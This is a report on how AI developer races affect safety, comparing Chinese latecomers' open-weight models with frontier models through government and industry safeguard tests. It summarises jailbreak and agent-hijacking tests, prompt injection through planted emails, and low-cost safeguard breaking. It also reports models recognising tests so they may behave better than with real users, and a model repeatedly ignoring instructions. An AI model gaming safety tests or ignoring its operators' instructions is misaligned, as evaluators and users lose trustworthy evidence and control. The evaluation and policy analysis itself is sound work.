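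A wider gap between the leader and a laggard can increase or reduce the danger. A laggard that is far behind doesn't cut safety, because it would have little chance of winning even if it did. One that is closer will cut safety if it is hostile enough to the leader. Catching up then makes the world safer, because the laggard no longer needs to take that risk. If the two are only moderately hostile, the laggard doesn't cut safety while it is behind, and the danger increases when it catches up.

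Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reach a more hopeful result about the developer that is behind. They model two firms that can speed up or pause at any time, while safety research advances at its own fixed pace. If the more capable firm gets ahead of that research, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. They describe an equilibrium called pacing, where the firm that is behind always races and the leader may pause until the other firm catches up. Both then advance at the speed of safety research.

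The follower's haste does no harm in this equilibrium because only the most capable model creates risk. Whether the firms can sustain pacing depends on the hazard rate once a firm is ahead of safety research:

- pacing is possible if the hazard is at least (1 − g)(α − β)
- endless racing is possible if the hazard is at most (1 − g)α

Here g is the speed of safety research as a fraction of the firms' top speed, α is how strongly a firm's own progress raises its profits, and β is how strongly its rival's progress lowers them. (These are different from the α and β above.) If g is 0.5, α is 2 and β is 1, the firms can sustain pacing only when the hazard is 0.5 or more, and racing only when it is 1 or less. Between 0.5 and 1, either can happen, though both firms would be better off pacing.

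A higher hazard makes restraint easier because a disaster would ruin the firms themselves. Secrecy makes restraint harder because a firm that can hide its progress until it releases a product can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

### Releasing early or letting a rival find the problems

A developer can also cut safety by skipping tests to release a model sooner. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) analyzes two identical firms over two periods. Each firm can release its model in the first period or spend that period testing it. Releasing a model reveals whether it is safe, and the firm withdraws it if it is unsafe. If a firm releases early and its model proves safe, it keeps more than half of the market when its rival enters later.

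The following example uses their formulas with invented numbers. The technology has a 10% chance of being unsafe, and the firms' models are so alike that either both are safe or both are unsafe. Testing would always detect the danger. A firm that has the market to itself earns 1 per period if its model is safe and pays 10 if it causes a catastrophe. Two firms split these amounts, but a firm that releases first keeps 70% of the later market.

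| | Rival releases early | Rival tests first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Firm releases early | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| Firm tests first | 0.27 | 0.45 |

(The figures are the firm's expected profit over both periods.)

Each firm earns more by releasing early, whatever its rival does. Yet both would earn more if they both tested, and the public would avoid a 10% chance of catastrophe. Choi and colleagues call this a race to the bottom. The race disappears if the first firm to release keeps only 55% of the later market. At around 58%, each firm wants to do whatever it expects the other to do, so the fear that its rival will release early can be enough to start the race.

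Greater danger can reverse the incentive. When the chance that the technology is unsafe rises above about 12% in this example, a firm whose rival releases early prefers to wait and learn from what happens. If testing catches only 70% of dangerous models, one firm releases early and the other waits within a narrow range of risk, up to about 14%. Latecomers that build their models much as the leaders do may also gain by being second, since the leader's customers discover the problems for them.

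Choi and colleagues begin their policy advice with liability, the part of the harm that a firm has to pay for. If D is the total harm and C is the benefit to customers for each dollar of profit, the ideal liability is D/(1 + C). When customers gain as much as the firm does, the firm should pay for half the harm. If it paid for all the harm, it would be too cautious, because it would receive only half of the benefit.

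Correctly set liability gives the two firms the right joint incentives, but each may still rush to get ahead of the other. Preventing that rush requires the advantage of being first to be smaller or the firms' technologies to be less similar. Governments may struggle to change either, so Choi and colleagues see a case for regulating releases directly.

### Are two rivals safer than ten?

Economists disagree about whether adding developers makes a race more dangerous. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, conclude that it does. In their model, firms race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at a wide range of mental work. Each firm divides its limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which reduces the chance of catastrophe but slows the firm down.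 Splitting the same total resources among more firms raises the share that goes to speed.

Once the market is crowded enough, firms keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. In UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would harm a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. Suppose winning safely is worth 10 to a firm, a catastrophe is worth −100 to everyone, and any winner has a 20% chance of causing one. A firm's expected value is then −12 if it wins and −20 if a rival wins.

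A year earlier, Polborn (2025) reached the opposite conclusion about the number of rivals in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*. In the paper's model, each developer chooses how tightly to restrict its own technology. Looser restrictions make the technology stronger, but a catastrophe occurs if the loosest developer crosses a threshold that nobody knows in advance. Every developer loses 1 in a catastrophe. Winning is worth less than 1, and its value can differ between developers.

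In Polborn's model, all developers end up with equally loose restrictions. The risk of a catastrophe depends on the loosest developer, so a developer that is stricter than that lowers its chance of winning without making a catastrophe less likely. The developer that values winning most therefore sets the standard for the others, whether it is ahead or behind. Developers can also end up with no restrictions at all, because if one drops all of its restrictions, the others gain nothing by keeping theirs. In the best equilibrium, a catastrophe is more likely with two developers than with three or ten.

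Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, sides with the later paper. In Gan's model, identical laboratories choose how much of their computing power to devote to making AI more capable. A laboratory that finishes earlier is more likely to win a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any laboratory ruins them all.

| Developers | Armstrong and colleagues | Polborn | Gan |
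| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 42% | 6.7% | 53% |
| 3 | 53% | 6.1% | 75% |
| 5 | 67% | 4.5% | 81% |

The figures are probabilities of catastrophe. The first column assumes that everyone knows everyone's capability and that enmity is 0.5. The second assumes that the benefit of winning is a tenth as large as the harm from a catastrophe. Gan took the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and fitted the rest of the model to it. None of these numbers is a forecast, so only the direction of change in each column is informative.

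The risk in the first column rises with the number of teams because the best two of five teams are usually closer together than two teams on their own. In Gan's model, each laboratory's share of the total danger shrinks as the number of laboratories grows, so each has less reason to slow down. Each also has more rivals from which it can take some chance of winning the prize. In Polborn's model, by contrast, a developer that loosens its restrictions beyond everyone else's raises the risk by the full amount. Its own ruin is just as bad for it however many rivals it has, but a slight improvement is less likely to beat nine rivals than one.

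Polborn's version seems to fit a danger that depends on a single threshold, such as a system becoming too powerful to control, while Gan's fits dangers that add up across developers. Polborn also leaves out limited resources, which Gan's result depends on.

### Winner-takes-all prizes and who bears the harm

How the prize is won has a large effect on risk in both Gan's and Polborn's models. In Gan's model with three laboratories, the risk falls from 75% to 12% if the prize no longer depends on speed. In Polborn's model, one number controls how much a small advantage improves the chance of winning. Making that number ten times as large raises the risk with two developers from 6.7% to 42%, even though winning is still worth only a tenth as much as avoiding a catastrophe.

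A latecomer that sells a cheap model to ordinary businesses is probably not competing for a winner-take-all prize. It can earn money without being first, and a slightly better model wins it some customers but not the whole market. So it has less reason to cut safety than a team in Armstrong and colleagues' race, though it would be tempted again if it thought the first company to build much more powerful AI would dominate the others.

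Developers also cut safety more when they take less account of the harm they might cause. If Gan's laboratories still competed for the prize but each took full account of the danger its own research adds, the risk would be 33%. If they followed a common rule that maximised their joint profits, the risk would be 6%, and they would take 69 months instead of 18 to reach the same capability. Tan (2025) similarly argues in *The Suicide Region* that the race stops only if developers have to bear the losses from ruin themselves, and calculates how much private liability would make waiting worthwhile again.

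Most of these economists assume that a disaster also ruins the developer that causes it. That assumption fits loss of control, but not a crime committed with a chatbot. The developer may survive such a crime with little damage, so it has less reason for caution than the economists' models imply. The assumption that only the winner or the most capable AI system can cause a disaster also makes laggards look safer than they may be. A latecomer's system can help a criminal without being the best. The version of Jensen and colleagues' model in which every developer can cause a disaster is closer to that situation.

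### Is the laggard poor or just behind?

In the single planner's economy, people spend more on safety as they grow richer. In the race models, developers with the same priorities can still choose different levels of safety because one is ahead. Money matters mainly by affecting how far ahead or behind they are. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* describes a firm's capability as how fast it could develop the technology without precautions, given its talent, money and other resources.

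A poor developer can therefore look as if it regards safety as a luxury when it is only trying to catch up. If each team knows only its own capability, a team with less money is weaker and cuts more safety, but a rich company that is equally weak because it started late cuts just as much. Alibaba would then behave like a start-up with the same capability, and the luxury-good explanation would be wrong.

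The two accounts also differ on what happens when every developer gets richer. If safety is a luxury, they should all devote a larger share of their resources to it. In Armstrong and colleagues' model with known capabilities, adding the same amount to both teams leaves the gap unchanged, so the leader is no safer. In Jensen and colleagues' model, cheaper computing in effect makes every developer richer, but it reduces safety when θ is high. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, giving each firm more resources lowers the risk from AGI in a market with few firms and raises it in a crowded one.

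Giving money only to the developer that is behind can raise the chance of disaster. In Armstrong and colleagues' example, narrowing the gap from 0.3 to 0.1 raises it from 40% to 80%. Making safety research more productive can also reduce risk less than expected, because developers may use some of the benefit to go faster. In Gan's model, a 25% increase in productivity would cut the risk from 75% to 63% if laboratories kept their original speed, but they speed up and the risk falls only to 66%.

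These economists did not include any effect of income on a developer's priorities in their models, so their results don't rule one out. A lack of money can also matter directly, because a company cannot pay more in damages than it owns. In the example based on Choi and colleagues' model, a firm with no rival would test first if it had to pay 10 for a catastrophe, but would release its model immediately if it could pay no more than 8 before going bankrupt.

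## How well safeguarded are latecomers' models today?

In mid-2026 the leading Chinese developers were roughly four to eight months behind the American frontier, close enough for the race models to apply to them. Much of what outsiders know about their models comes from two government bodies, the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI).

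### How far behind are they?

In April 2026 CAISI tested V4 Pro, an open-weight model from DeepSeek, on nine benchmarks covering hacking, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It combined the scores with a method that psychologists developed for exams. Each model has an ability, θ, each task has a difficulty, δ, and

chance of solving the task = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI estimates models' abilities and tasks' difficulties together, scoring ability on a scale where 400 extra points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. V4 Pro scored 800, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 999 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. If V4 Pro solves a task half the time, these scores imply that Opus 4.6 solves it about 76% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%. V4 Pro performed about as well as OpenAI's earlier GPT-5, so CAISI estimated the lag as the roughly eight months between their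 releases.

DeepSeek's own figures made V4 Pro look as good as models that were only two months old. In CAISI's tests, it came close to the American models on well-known public benchmarks but did much worse on tests whose questions developers were unlikely to have seen. On PortBench, a private test of rewriting a program in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44%, Opus 4.6 60% and GPT-5.5 78%. CAISI is part of the US government, which wants American companies to win, and that is a reason to be wary of its verdict on a Chinese rival. But it chose its benchmarks before seeing the results, and it reproduced some of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it was running the model correctly.

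Z.AI was similarly optimistic about GLM-5.2, the open-weight model it released in June 2026, and placed it between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), it was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time, but only about as good as GPT-5.2, which was six months old.

The British estimates are a little shorter, partly because they cover only hacking. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports results on 70 short tasks and on longer simulated attacks against whole networks.

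| Model | What the testers compared | Frontier model it matched | Lag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Overall ability (CAISI) | GPT-5 | 8 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Short hacking tasks (UK AISI) | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Overall ability (CAISI) | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks (UK AISI) | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Long simulated attacks (UK AISI) | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |

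For most of 2025, UK AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months, so the latecomers were catching up on hacking. But this lag only measures the age of the model that a latecomer has matched. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that UK AISI had recorded, and neither GLM-5.2 nor V4 Pro had matched them. These results did not show how long that would take.

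The latecomers' models were also cheaper to run. At the developers' advertised prices, one long simulated attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with V4 Pro for the price of one with Opus, though each would be less likely to succeed.

### What GLM-5.2 refused to do

CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 is its most detailed public look at a latecomer's safeguards in 2026, and the results are mixed.

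The testers first sent 30 plainly malicious hacking requests to GLM-5.2. It refused most of them, even when the testers added a jailbreak, a technique for getting past a model's refusals. They then gave it ten tasks that involved turning a known software flaw into a working attack but stated no bad intention, and it refused none. A security researcher might have good reasons to ask for the same thing, so refusing isn't always right. Still, GLM-5.2 seems to have responded more to how a request was worded than to what the request would produce.

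GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models, but less often than the other Chinese models.

CAISI also tested whether outsiders could hijack GLM-5.2 while it worked as an agent, for example by planting instructions in an email it would read. None of 31 publicly known attacks worked. An automated system that kept generating new attacks eventually had some success, but it needed more attempts than with the other open-weight models and fewer than with the American closed ones.

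Hijacking mainly hurts the customer who deployed the agent, while help with a biological weapon hurts strangers. GLM-5.2 was closer to the American models on hijacking than on biological weapons, as we would expect if Z.AI reduced the harms its customers notice before the ones they don't. Refusing openly malicious hacking requests doesn't fit this pattern as neatly, because it also protects strangers.

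These results come from small samples of thirty requests and ten tasks. In the biology test, CAISI measured whether GLM-5.2 answered and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were right, and a confident wrong answer may be harmless. CAISI also ran the model on its own servers, so it did not test any filters Z.AI applies on its own service. That is a fair test of a model anyone can download, but it may make Z.AI's service look less safe than it is. The results also overstate how well the model would resist a determined attacker, because someone who has the weights can remove the refusals.

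Chinese developers seem able to influence what their models say when they have a reason to. In late 2025 CAISI asked Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking about subjects on which the Chinese Communist Party has an official line. The model's answers matched about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese and 7% in English. Some of this agreement may come from the Chinese text it learned from. But if Moonshot trained the model to follow the official line, the company could presumably also have trained it to be more careful about cyberattacks.

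### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

CAISI and UK AISI jointly tested Moonshot's next major model, Kimi K3, in July 2026. They looked only at hacking and could run only some of their usual tests because of how the model was hosted. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to build exploits (programs that take advantage of a software flaw) or from carrying out simulated attacks.

Kimi K3 was better at cyberattacks than GLM-5.2 but well behind the leading models. On ExploitBench, which uses 41 recent flaws in the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript, Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Kimi K3 never ran code of its choosing on the target, the most serious kind of exploit, while the most capable models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models.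 It finished the attack once in ten attempts, while the two best models did so six and seven times.

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) warns that the simulated network had no defenders and did not penalise an attacker for setting off alarms, so the result applies to small, badly defended companies and not to a bank. A difference of two or three points between models also means little, because CAISI's earlier report gave GLM-5.2 a score of 21.4% on ExploitBench instead of 24%.

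Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in August 2026, two months after GLM-5.2. In early December it was still the newest model with an assessment listed by NIST, the standards institute that houses CAISI. CAISI found it the best open-weight model at hacking, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). Japan's AI Safety Institute found it more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to a Japanese news report, *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (日本時事新聞, 2026).

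In simulated tests by Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time and never got past Claude's. Anthropic competes with Z.AI and chose the tests, so these figures would be weak evidence on their own. But they are consistent with the two governments' findings that neither GLM-5.2 nor Kimi K3 refused to build exploits.

Irregular, a security research firm, tested Z.AI's GLM-5.3 on 13 multi-stage attacks. The model completed three at least once, the best result Irregular has recorded for an openly available model, though it still trailed the leading models. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) adds that the model repeatedly ignored instructions in separate tests. A model that ignores instructions is also a problem for paying customers, who may push Z.AI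 to fix it.

### Grades for nine companies

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks, grades AI companies about twice a year. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, seven experts graded nine companies in six areas on a scale from 0 (F) to 4.0 (A). Anthropic came first with 2.66, a C+. Three companies failed: xAI with 0.65, DeepSeek with 0.47 and Mistral with 0.33. The institute was still featuring this edition on its home page at the start of December.

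The index assesses companies more than their models. A company's overall score is the average of its scores in the six areas, so two of them, governance and information sharing, make up a third of the total. In those two areas the experts considered, for example, whether a company protects whistleblowers and publishes the instructions it gives its chatbot. Only one area, Current Harms, includes benchmark tests of how the models behave, and the experts also considered privacy and military contracts when scoring it.

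The Chinese companies do much better in that area than in the others:

| Company | Overall | Current Harms | Risk Assessment | Governance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | C+ | B |
| OpenAI | C | C | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C+ | C- |
| Meta | D+ | D- | D+ | D+ |
| Z.AI | D- | C- | F | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | C- | F | D- |
| xAI | F | F | D- | F |
| DeepSeek | F | D- | F | F |
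| Mistral | F | F | F | F |

Z.AI and Alibaba score one step below OpenAI and Google DeepMind on Current Harms, and well above Meta. But they fail on Risk Assessment, which covers testing for dangerous capabilities and letting outsiders check the results. Again, the harms that users notice seem to have received more attention than the catastrophic ones.

Some of the gap between companies may come from differences in what they disclose. The experts relied mostly on public documents, so they could not always tell a company that does little from one that does a lot but doesn't publicize it. The institute says it cannot assess what companies spend on protecting their models from theft. It also sent the companies a survey, and answering it counts towards the score. The five companies that answered took the top five places. Careful companies may be more willing to answer, but the experts also had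 less evidence to credit for companies that did not.

Another indicator is whether a company endorsed a 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree it would be safe. A developer could reasonably disagree with that policy and still have excellent safeguards.

### Which developers have weak safeguards?

The following table puts the index next to other facts about the companies. Moonshot is included although the institute did not grade it.

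| Developer | Country | Size | Capability lag | Index score | Safeguard test in 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | United States | Large | At the frontier | 2.66 | Claude Fable 5 held |
| OpenAI | United States | Large | At the frontier | 2.28 | GPT-5.6 Sol held |
| Google DeepMind | United States | Giant | At the frontier | 2.01 | Gemini 3.1 Pro broke for under $300 |
| Meta | United States | Giant | – | 1.32 | – |
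| Z.AI | China | Small | 4 to 7 months | 0.88 | GLM-5.2 refused no exploit tasks |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | Giant | – | 0.87 | – |
| xAI | United States | Large | – | 0.65 | Grok 4.5 broke for under $300 |
| DeepSeek | China | Small | 5 to 8 months | 0.47 | V4 Pro refused a few hacking tasks |
| Mistral | France | Small | – | 0.33 | – |
| Moonshot AI | China | Small | Behind the leaders | – | Kimi K3 attempted the attacks |

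(Size is a rough classification of the company or its parent, and Google DeepMind, though based in London, counts as American because Google owns it. A dash means that there is no comparable figure.)

The results for the four American models come from FAR.AI, a research organisation, which estimated how much it would cost an attacker to get each model to help reliably with a chemical, biological or cyber attack. These estimates are not directly comparable with the results of the government tests.

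National income explains some of the differences in index scores, but it seems unlikely to be the main cause. When companies from different countries are paired, the one from the richer country scores higher in 18 of 23 pairs, mainly because the three frontier developers are all American. Without those three, the company from the richer country scores higher in only 6 of 11 pairs. The three failing companies are from the United States, China and France, and France's Mistral scores below all three Chinese companies although France is much richer than China.

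Company size doesn't explain the scores any better. Alibaba is far larger than Z.AI, which had revenue of $105 million in 2025, yet they score 0.87 and 0.88. Meta has far more money than Anthropic had when it began its safety work as a start-up, but Meta's score is half of Anthropic's.

Revenue may also understate what a young company can afford. CAISI reports that investors valued Z.AI at about $65 billion in July 2026, over 600 times its 2025 revenue. The $50 million safety programme in the earlier example would take almost half of that revenue, but Z.AI could pay for it by selling shares worth less than 0.1% of the company. If Z.AI has no such programme, a lack of money is probably not the reason.

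Being at the frontier matches the index scores best, since the three frontier developers have the three highest. It matches the safeguard test results less well. Google DeepMind is at the frontier and one of the richest developers in the world, but Gemini 3.1 Pro's safeguards were as cheap to break as those of Grok 4.5, whose maker failed the index. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI has proposed a minimum standard made up entirely of defences that other developers already use. Google could surely afford those defences, so the weakness more likely came from its priorities or a lack of attention.

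Open-weight models also tend to have weak safeguards. The safeguards on GLM-5.2, V4 Pro and Kimi K3, which are all open-weight, did little to stop the government testers from using the models for hacking. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that open-weight models also did worst on a tracker of how models behave as autonomous agents. Part of this is unavoidable with open release. The index probably penalises open release as well, since one of its indicators is whether a company prevents users from removing safeguards through fine-tuning. But Grok 4.5 also did badly, even though xAI could have protected it with filters on its own servers.

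Nine companies are too few to show which of these explanations is right. With a sample this small, a correlation must exceed about 0.67 to pass the usual test of statistical significance, and a researcher who tries four unrelated explanations has about a 19% chance that at least one will pass by luck. The companies also differ in several ways at once. The frontier developers are American, rich and closed, and two of them began with an unusual interest in safety. The most informative comparisons are between companies that share most of these traits, such as Alibaba and Z.AI, or OpenAI and xAI. Wealth does not seem to explain the result in either pair.

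### Comparing models of equal capability

The fairer comparison is between models of equal capability, just as van Benthem compared countries at equal incomes. If latecomers leapfrog, their models should have at least as many safeguards as the frontier developers' models had at the same capability.

| Latecomer's model | Frontier model of similar capability | What the frontier developer did | What the latecomer did |
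| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) | GPT-5 (August 2025) | Kept the weights private and monitored use | Published the weights |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Opus 4.6 (February 2026), at hacking | Kept the weights private and ran filters | Published the weights |
| GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | Mythos Preview (April 2026), at building exploits | Gave access to selected defenders | Published the weights after two weeks |

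When OpenAI released GPT-5, it treated the model's reasoning version as possibly able to help a novice make a biological or chemical weapon, although it had no firm evidence of this. It used automated monitors to look for dangerous conversations and could ban the people who had them. Anyone can run V4 Pro without monitors or bans. V4 Pro is trained to refuse some requests, but in hacking tests UK AISI found that it only occasionally refused a short task and that its safeguards barely hindered the testers.

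The comparison is less clear for hacking than for biology, because OpenAI did not put GPT-5 in its high-risk category for cyberattacks and gave it fewer protections there. CAISI tested only V4 Pro's capabilities, so there is no equivalent measure of how the two models respond to the same dangerous questions. Using GPT-5 also favors DeepSeek, because if V4 Pro were as capable as DeepSeek's own figures suggest, the right comparison would be with models from early 2026.

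The second pair is easier to compare, since CAISI tested the safeguards of both companies' models in the same report. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 at hacking but answered more of the sensitive biology questions than the American models did. The comparison is still imperfect, because CAISI did not establish that the two models were equally capable in biology, and because it tested Opus 4.6 months after its release, by which time Anthropic could have improved the filters around it.

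Anthropic proposed the third comparison, which is with its own model, Mythos Preview. Rather than release the model to the public, Anthropic gave it to trusted defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software before attackers had anything similar. Z.AI held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks and then let anyone download them. Irregular's results suggest that GLM-5.3 still trails the leading models, so the comparison may be somewhat unfair. But if GLM-5.3 is even close in capability, the difference between the two releases is very large.

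In all three pairs, the latecomer released its model with fewer safeguards than the frontier developer had used at a similar level of capability. The late industrialisers Van Benthem studied did about as well as their predecessors, but AI latecomers seem to be doing worse.

However, each pair compares an open-weight model with a closed one, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of being late from the effect of being open. OpenAI has also published the weights of some of its less capable models, and it cannot monitor how people use those either. A better test would use a latecomer that keeps its weights private. The latecomers also released their models when defenders already had stronger ones, which should reduce the harm somewhat.

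### Are latecomers becoming more careful?

Z.AI improved on its usual practice with GLM-5.3. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company said the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws that it would delay publishing the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safeguards. It worked with selected security partners during that time. It also said it had trained the model to reject malicious tasks and added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work.

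*China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) quotes a researcher at Concordia AI who believed that no Chinese developer had publicly delayed releasing a model's weights for safety reasons before. The researcher is not a neutral observer, because Concordia wrote its guide to open-weight risks with Z.AI, but the delay did happen and Z.AI gave something up by waiting. The benefits of the delay were probably small, because two weeks is enough to find and fix some problems, but the screening and monitoring work only on Z.AI's own servers. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* calls these measures temporary guardrails and notes that OpenAI and Anthropic still require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models.

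GLM-5.2 also resisted attacks better than the other Chinese models CAISI tested. In 2025, CAISI had found that DeepSeek's models lagged behind American ones in both security and performance. But GLM-5.2 comes from a different company, Z.AI, so its better result could mean that Z.AI is more careful than DeepSeek rather than that Chinese developers in general are improving.

The index gives less reason for optimism. Between the winter 2025 and summer 2026 editions, DeepSeek fell from a D to an F, Z.AI fell from a D to a D- and Alibaba stayed at a D-. Some of the decline may come from changes to the index, which gained two indicators and a new expert. The experts also saw no evidence from after 3 June, so they could not give Z.AI credit for delaying GLM-5.3. But they noted that none of the three Chinese companies had published a safety framework, the document in which a developer explains which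 dangers it tests for and what it will do if it finds them, although Z.AI had helped write a guide for others. Mistral had no framework either, while Meta and xAI had both published fuller ones. The experts found nothing linking dangerous test results to release decisions at xAI, so its framework may have had little effect.

Better test results will also become harder to trust. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that within a few months Chinese models went from almost never noticing that they were being tested to noticing nearly as often as American ones. V4 Pro, for example, wrote in its reasoning that a scenario was probably fictional. A model that can recognise a test may behave better in it than it does with real users. If the next Chinese models refuse more often in tests, testers should therefore be as cautious about the results as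 they already have to be with American models.

Meanwhile, according to the Future of Life Institute, the frontier developers Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models came close to certain dangers. Some of them now make a pause depend on what competitors do. Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind have also said they could support a wider pause, but only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time under rules that everyone could verify.

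The weakened pledges fit the race models, in which a rival close behind leads the front-runner to take more risks. They fit the luxury-good explanation poorly, because these companies were growing richer and should have been willing to promise more. But a company can weaken its pledges without spending less on safety. Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause unilaterally, yet in November it delayed training its next model on safety grounds. It may be spending more on safety than ever while keeping more freedom to decide when to pause.

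The weaker pledges could still affect latecomers. A company such as Z.AI can easily copy a rule from a frontier developer's framework, and investors or regulators can ask why it hasn't. But if frontier developers make their rules depend on what competitors do, a latecomer that copies those rules will promise very little, because it always has a competitor ahead of it.

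## Do laws and customers make latecomers adopt safeguards?

A latecomer with little reason of its own to adopt safeguards may still adopt them if a government or customers insist. American carmakers fitted better exhaust controls at home than in China because American law required them. Sometimes a strict law in one place also changes what companies sell everywhere else.

California's limits on car exhaust are the best-known example. Federal law normally stops American states from setting their own limits, but Congress made an exception for California because of the smog in Los Angeles. Carmakers did not want to lose the state's drivers, so they built cleaner cars for them, and in 1990 Congress tightened the national limits to roughly California's level. German companies, which sold many cars in California in the 1980s, had already learned to fit catalytic converters, so they supported strict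 European limits that would cost their French and Italian rivals more. The political scientist David Vogel named this spread of strict standards the "California effect" in *Trading Up* (1995).

The legal scholar Anu Bradford later described a "Brussels effect", in which companies around the world follow European rules. Some do so because selling one version of a product everywhere is cheaper than making two. Others have to because their own governments copied the rules, as China did with Europe's exhaust limits. *The Brussels Effect* (2020) lists five conditions for companies to follow such rules when their own governments don't require it, and AI only partly meets them.

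| Condition | Exhaust limits in California | Safety rules for AI in Europe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The market is too valuable to leave | Yes | Yes, for companies that earn money there |
| The regulator can enforce its rules | Yes | Partly, since it has few staff |
| The rules are strict | Yes | Mainly for the most advanced models |
| Companies cannot escape by moving | Yes, because the drivers stay in California | Yes for paid services, less so for downloads |
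| One version is cheaper than two | Often | Yes for safety training, no for filters |

Whether the last condition holds depends on the safeguard. If a developer trains its model to refuse certain requests for the European market, users everywhere get the same refusals, because training a second model for the rest of the world would be very expensive. But a filter runs on the developer's servers, so the developer can switch it on only for European accounts. A developer can also keep a model out of Europe altogether. In 2024, Meta's licence for its Llama 3.2 image models excluded companies based in the EU.

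### What the European Union requires

The EU's AI Act covers foreign companies that offer AI systems in Europe. It can also apply when organisations in Europe use a foreign system's output (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). Every developer of a general-purpose model has to document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. According to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026), developers of the most advanced models must also address risks such as cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control. Regardless of the developer's revenue, the Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, and the European Commission can add others.

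Open-weight models get only a limited exemption. A developer that publishes a model under a free and open licence can skip most of the documentation, but it still needs the copyright policy and the training summary. If the model counts as one of the most advanced, the exemption no longer applies, and the developer has the same safety duties as a company that keeps its weights private.

An amendment called the AI Omnibus postponed much of the rest of the Act in July 2026 (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). The rules for general-purpose models stayed on schedule, according to National Law Review.

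| Date | What starts to apply |
| --- | --- |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for developers of new general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's power to enforce those duties |
| 2 December 2026 | Machine-readable marks on the output of older AI systems |
| 2 August 2027 | Duties for general-purpose models released before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit |
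| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI inside products such as medical devices |

(The December 2026 date comes from AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a Slovenian regulator's guide.)

The European Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The maximum is whichever is higher, so a small developer can be fined a larger share of its turnover than a big one. For Z.AI, 3% of 2025 revenue would be about $3 million, so the maximum fine would be €15 million, or about a sixth of that revenue.

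The EU has barely begun to enforce its AI Act. The unit of its AI Office that evaluates models had 36 staff when it gained its powers (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In September a Commission spokesman warned that the EU could even recall models, but he was answering a question about OpenAI's agents (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). With so few staff, the office may well concentrate on the frontier developers, whose failures are in the news, and leave latecomers until later.

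### Can a downloadable model escape the law?

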